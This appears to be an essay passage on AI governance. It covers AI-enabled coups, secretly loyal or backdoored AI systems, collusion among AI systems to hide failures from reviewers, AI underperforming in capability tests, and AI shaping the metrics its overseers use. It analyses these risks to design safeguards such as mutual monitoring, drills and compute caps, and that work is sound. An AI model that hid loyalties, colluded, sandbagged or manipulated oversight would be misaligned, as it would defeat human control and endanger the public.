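*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) suggests that such an acceleration could happen once AI systems do all the work of AI research. It cites Davidson's estimate of a 40 percent chance that software improvements alone would produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after that point. A developer four months behind could then face a gap like the one between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, which came out about three years apart. The estimate is one researcher's forecast, and it depends on AI taking over the research completely.

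They give other reasons to expect a lasting lead. The cost of developing the most advanced models was rising 2.5-fold a year, so fewer and fewer organizations could afford to develop them. Governments may merge projects for security. A leader could also use its advantage to buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on its competitors or sabotage them. Others may see such a lead coming and strike first.

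However, there is evidence that followers have been catching up. More than 20 groups trained models near the frontier after 2020, compared with four in the two decades before. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was falling by two-thirds each year, and developers such as China's DeepSeek came close to the best models with relatively little computing power. Thieves may also steal models, and higher profits may attract new companies.

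Davidson and colleagues consider these reasons weaker overall, and the two cost trends support that judgment. Take a model that costs $1 billion today. If computing prices stay the same, somebody could match it in two years for about $110 million, but by then the newest model would cost over $6 billion. Followers could match old models cheaply without getting closer to the leader. This would be bad for a polycentric defense, because small groups would acquire dangerous tools while the other centers still could not restrain the strongest one. However, all these figures date from April 2025, and past trends are a poor guide to a period in which AI systems do much of the research.

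### Seizing power with AI

One of a center's own leaders can also seize control of it. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, and some coups have failed because soldiers refused to take part. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI systems better than top human experts at tasks such as weapons design, hacking and strategy could remove this protection in three ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only one person. Someone could build secretly loyal AI systems that pass every test and later follow a hidden agenda. Or a few executives or officials could keep the most powerful systems to themselves.

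Secret loyalty is the most dangerous of these for an arrangement with many centers. An executive could instruct a company's research AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. That generation would do the same to its successors, until loyal systems were running armies and monitoring agencies. Even if ten agencies bought ten different products, all of them could depend on designs by the same compromised AI systems.

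Researchers have already trained language models to behave normally until a trigger appears and then pursue a hidden aim. Davidson and colleagues describe a more demanding case, in which a system is secretly loyal to someone and can serve them flexibly in situations nobody planned for. The experiments therefore show that a model can hide an aim, but not that a hidden loyalty could survive years of deployment and lead to a coup.

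Davidson and colleagues propose largely polycentric remedies. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers, and no one person would command enough of it to stage a coup. Systems from different developers would monitor one another, and independent auditors would examine the models, training data and code. They point out that these remedies stop working if one project gets far ahead, since auditors with weaker AI may not find what the leader has hidden. A lasting lead would therefore remove the main protection against secret loyalty.

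Deciding who should have access to dangerous capabilities is hard, because restricting them to one group makes a coup easier, while releasing them to everybody helps terrorists. Davidson and colleagues would give strategic advice to many people, including legislators from all parties, and give hacking tools first to those who secure critical systems. They would also have several branches of government oversee military research. A single national project would improve security and reduce racing, but they would accept one only if other risks made it necessary.

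They make no claim about how many leaders would attempt a coup, and they admit that a powerful leader could dismantle many of the safeguards along the way. But leaders may never consider a coup if the opportunity doesn't arise, so the safeguards can still help.

A human who seized power this way might not keep it. In the forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one reader argued that the plotter would have to trust the AI systems to carry out the seizure and could not easily use people to control them. If the systems had aims of their own, they would have a much easier path to power.

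### Collusion among AI centers

Protective AI systems might also work together against the people they protect, without any human plotting it. The closest real case is the agents METR investigated in 2026, but they came from one developer. Predictions about systems from rival developers rest mostly on reasoning rather than observed cases.

Suppose one of ten AI systems proposes that they all conceal a failure from the review panel, and each of the other nine has a one-in-five chance of reporting the proposal. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them reports it is

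0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13

If all nine run the same model and always decide alike, it is 0.8. Differences between AI models would therefore make conspiracies harder, as well as reducing shared mistakes, provided the systems start out with some inclination to report. Davidson and colleagues want developers to configure AI systems to alert several independent parties if anyone asks for help with a coup, and the same rule could cover requests from other AI systems.

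Competition authorities break up cartels partly by sparing the first company that confesses from penalties. The disease watch could likewise spare the first operator whose system exposes a plot. The penalty has to fall on the operator because an AI system has no money or license to lose.

Rost suggests that several superintelligent systems with different objectives might check one another, though he leaves the idea for others to work out. Such an arrangement would make it harder for any one system to dominate the rest, but even if the systems balanced one another perfectly, people could be left with nothing to decide.

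### When people only approve

According to Rost, theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and ruled think in roughly similar ways. A judge may write a 200-page opinion, but a patient citizen can follow it. An AI system's reasoning may be hard to follow because researchers lack the tools to inspect it, and they may be able to develop those tools. But the reasoning may also be beyond human understanding, and then even tools that gave full access to it would not help.

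Rost calls a gap in ability "bounded" as long as overseers can still judge the work for themselves, as legislators can with a central bank, and "radical" once they no longer can. The overseers' separate checks then fail together from a common cause, because understanding the system's reasons, assessing its performance and contesting its decisions all depend on the same lost ability.

People could still judge the system by its results, as patients judge surgeons. Rost considers this the most promising basis for trusting such a system, but he worries that a far more capable system could influence the figures people used to judge it, and change the world so much that nobody could say what would have happened otherwise.

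Rost takes his standards from democratic theory, so a critic could say that a superintelligence was bound to fall short. He answers that existing institutions get mixed results on the same standards. Central banks, for instance, largely meet the accountability standard. This only partly answers the objection, because every institution that does well in his comparison has humans in charge. Still, whether or not the standards are fair to a superintelligence, they describe what people would lose.

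People could lose authority without such a leap in ability. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of this work, each institution has less reason to consider what people want, and those who profit can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Competition can cause this without anyone intending it, because an institution that keeps slower and more expensive humans may lose to one that doesn't.

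The argument describes incentives but does not establish how quickly they would take effect or how large the effect would be. Voters could tax AI profits, reserve certain decisions for people and refuse to abolish their own rights, but they would need to do so while governments still depended on them. A state funded by oil can often ignore its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes, and AI could put many more states in that position.

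A human institution remains a real center if it can tell good proposals from bad ones and its refusals take effect. A high approval rate doesn't prove that it has lost this ability, since a good AI system's proposals deserve approval most of the time. The review panel could test the institution with drills. Suppose the panel sends a health ministry 100 sound plans and 100 with planted errors. If the ministry approves 97 of the sound plans and 95 of the flawed ones, it has the final say in law but adds almost nothing to safety. If it approves 90 of the sound plans and only 20 of the flawed ones, its human reviewers are making a real contribution. The panel would need to repeat the drill whenever the AI system improved, and somebody would have to plant errors subtle enough to resemble the system's own.

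### Keeping human authority real

One way to help the ministry is to give it its own AI adviser. If a parliament, a court and a ministry each had an adviser loyal to that institution, one adviser could point out a weakness that another had missed. People often find it easier to choose between two arguments than to find the flaw in one. The advisers would have to run on dissimilar models, since similar models make similar mistakes. They would also need comparable ability, or the most capable one would win arguments it should lose. Each institution might also just do what its adviser recommends. The drills would reveal this if the panel also planted errors in the advice.

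People can control an AI center's electricity, chips and money without understanding its reasoning, and a center that needs these from human institutions has to take those institutions into account. But officials may hesitate to cut off a system that protects their own citizens. They could prepare by scheduling one-day shutdowns of parts of the system, during which people and backup systems do the work. Kulveit's argument also applies here, because AI systems that ran the mines, factories and power stations would no longer depend on people for supplies.

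A limit on growth would deal more directly with a leader that keeps increasing its lead. The shared rules could cap each center's share of the world's AI computing power, which inspectors can estimate reasonably well. But better methods get more out of the same chips. If two centers have the same number of chips and start with equal output, and one triples its output per chip each year while the other doubles it, the first will produce about five times as much after four years (81 times the starting output, compared with 16). The cap would therefore also have to cover tested capability, which a center might hide by having its system underperform in the tests.

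Such a limit also has to take effect early. In the example with five centers, the leader holds a third of the total after two years, and half of the remaining power is then no longer enough to overpower it. If inspectors and courts need a year to confirm a violation and respond, they would have to start by the end of the first year, when the leader holds only about 26 percent. They could ask it to slow down, which would reduce protection somewhat, or to share its methods, which would spread dangerous knowledge. The leader has reason to accept either request at 26 percent, because the others could still stop it, but at 50 percent they could no longer force it to accept.
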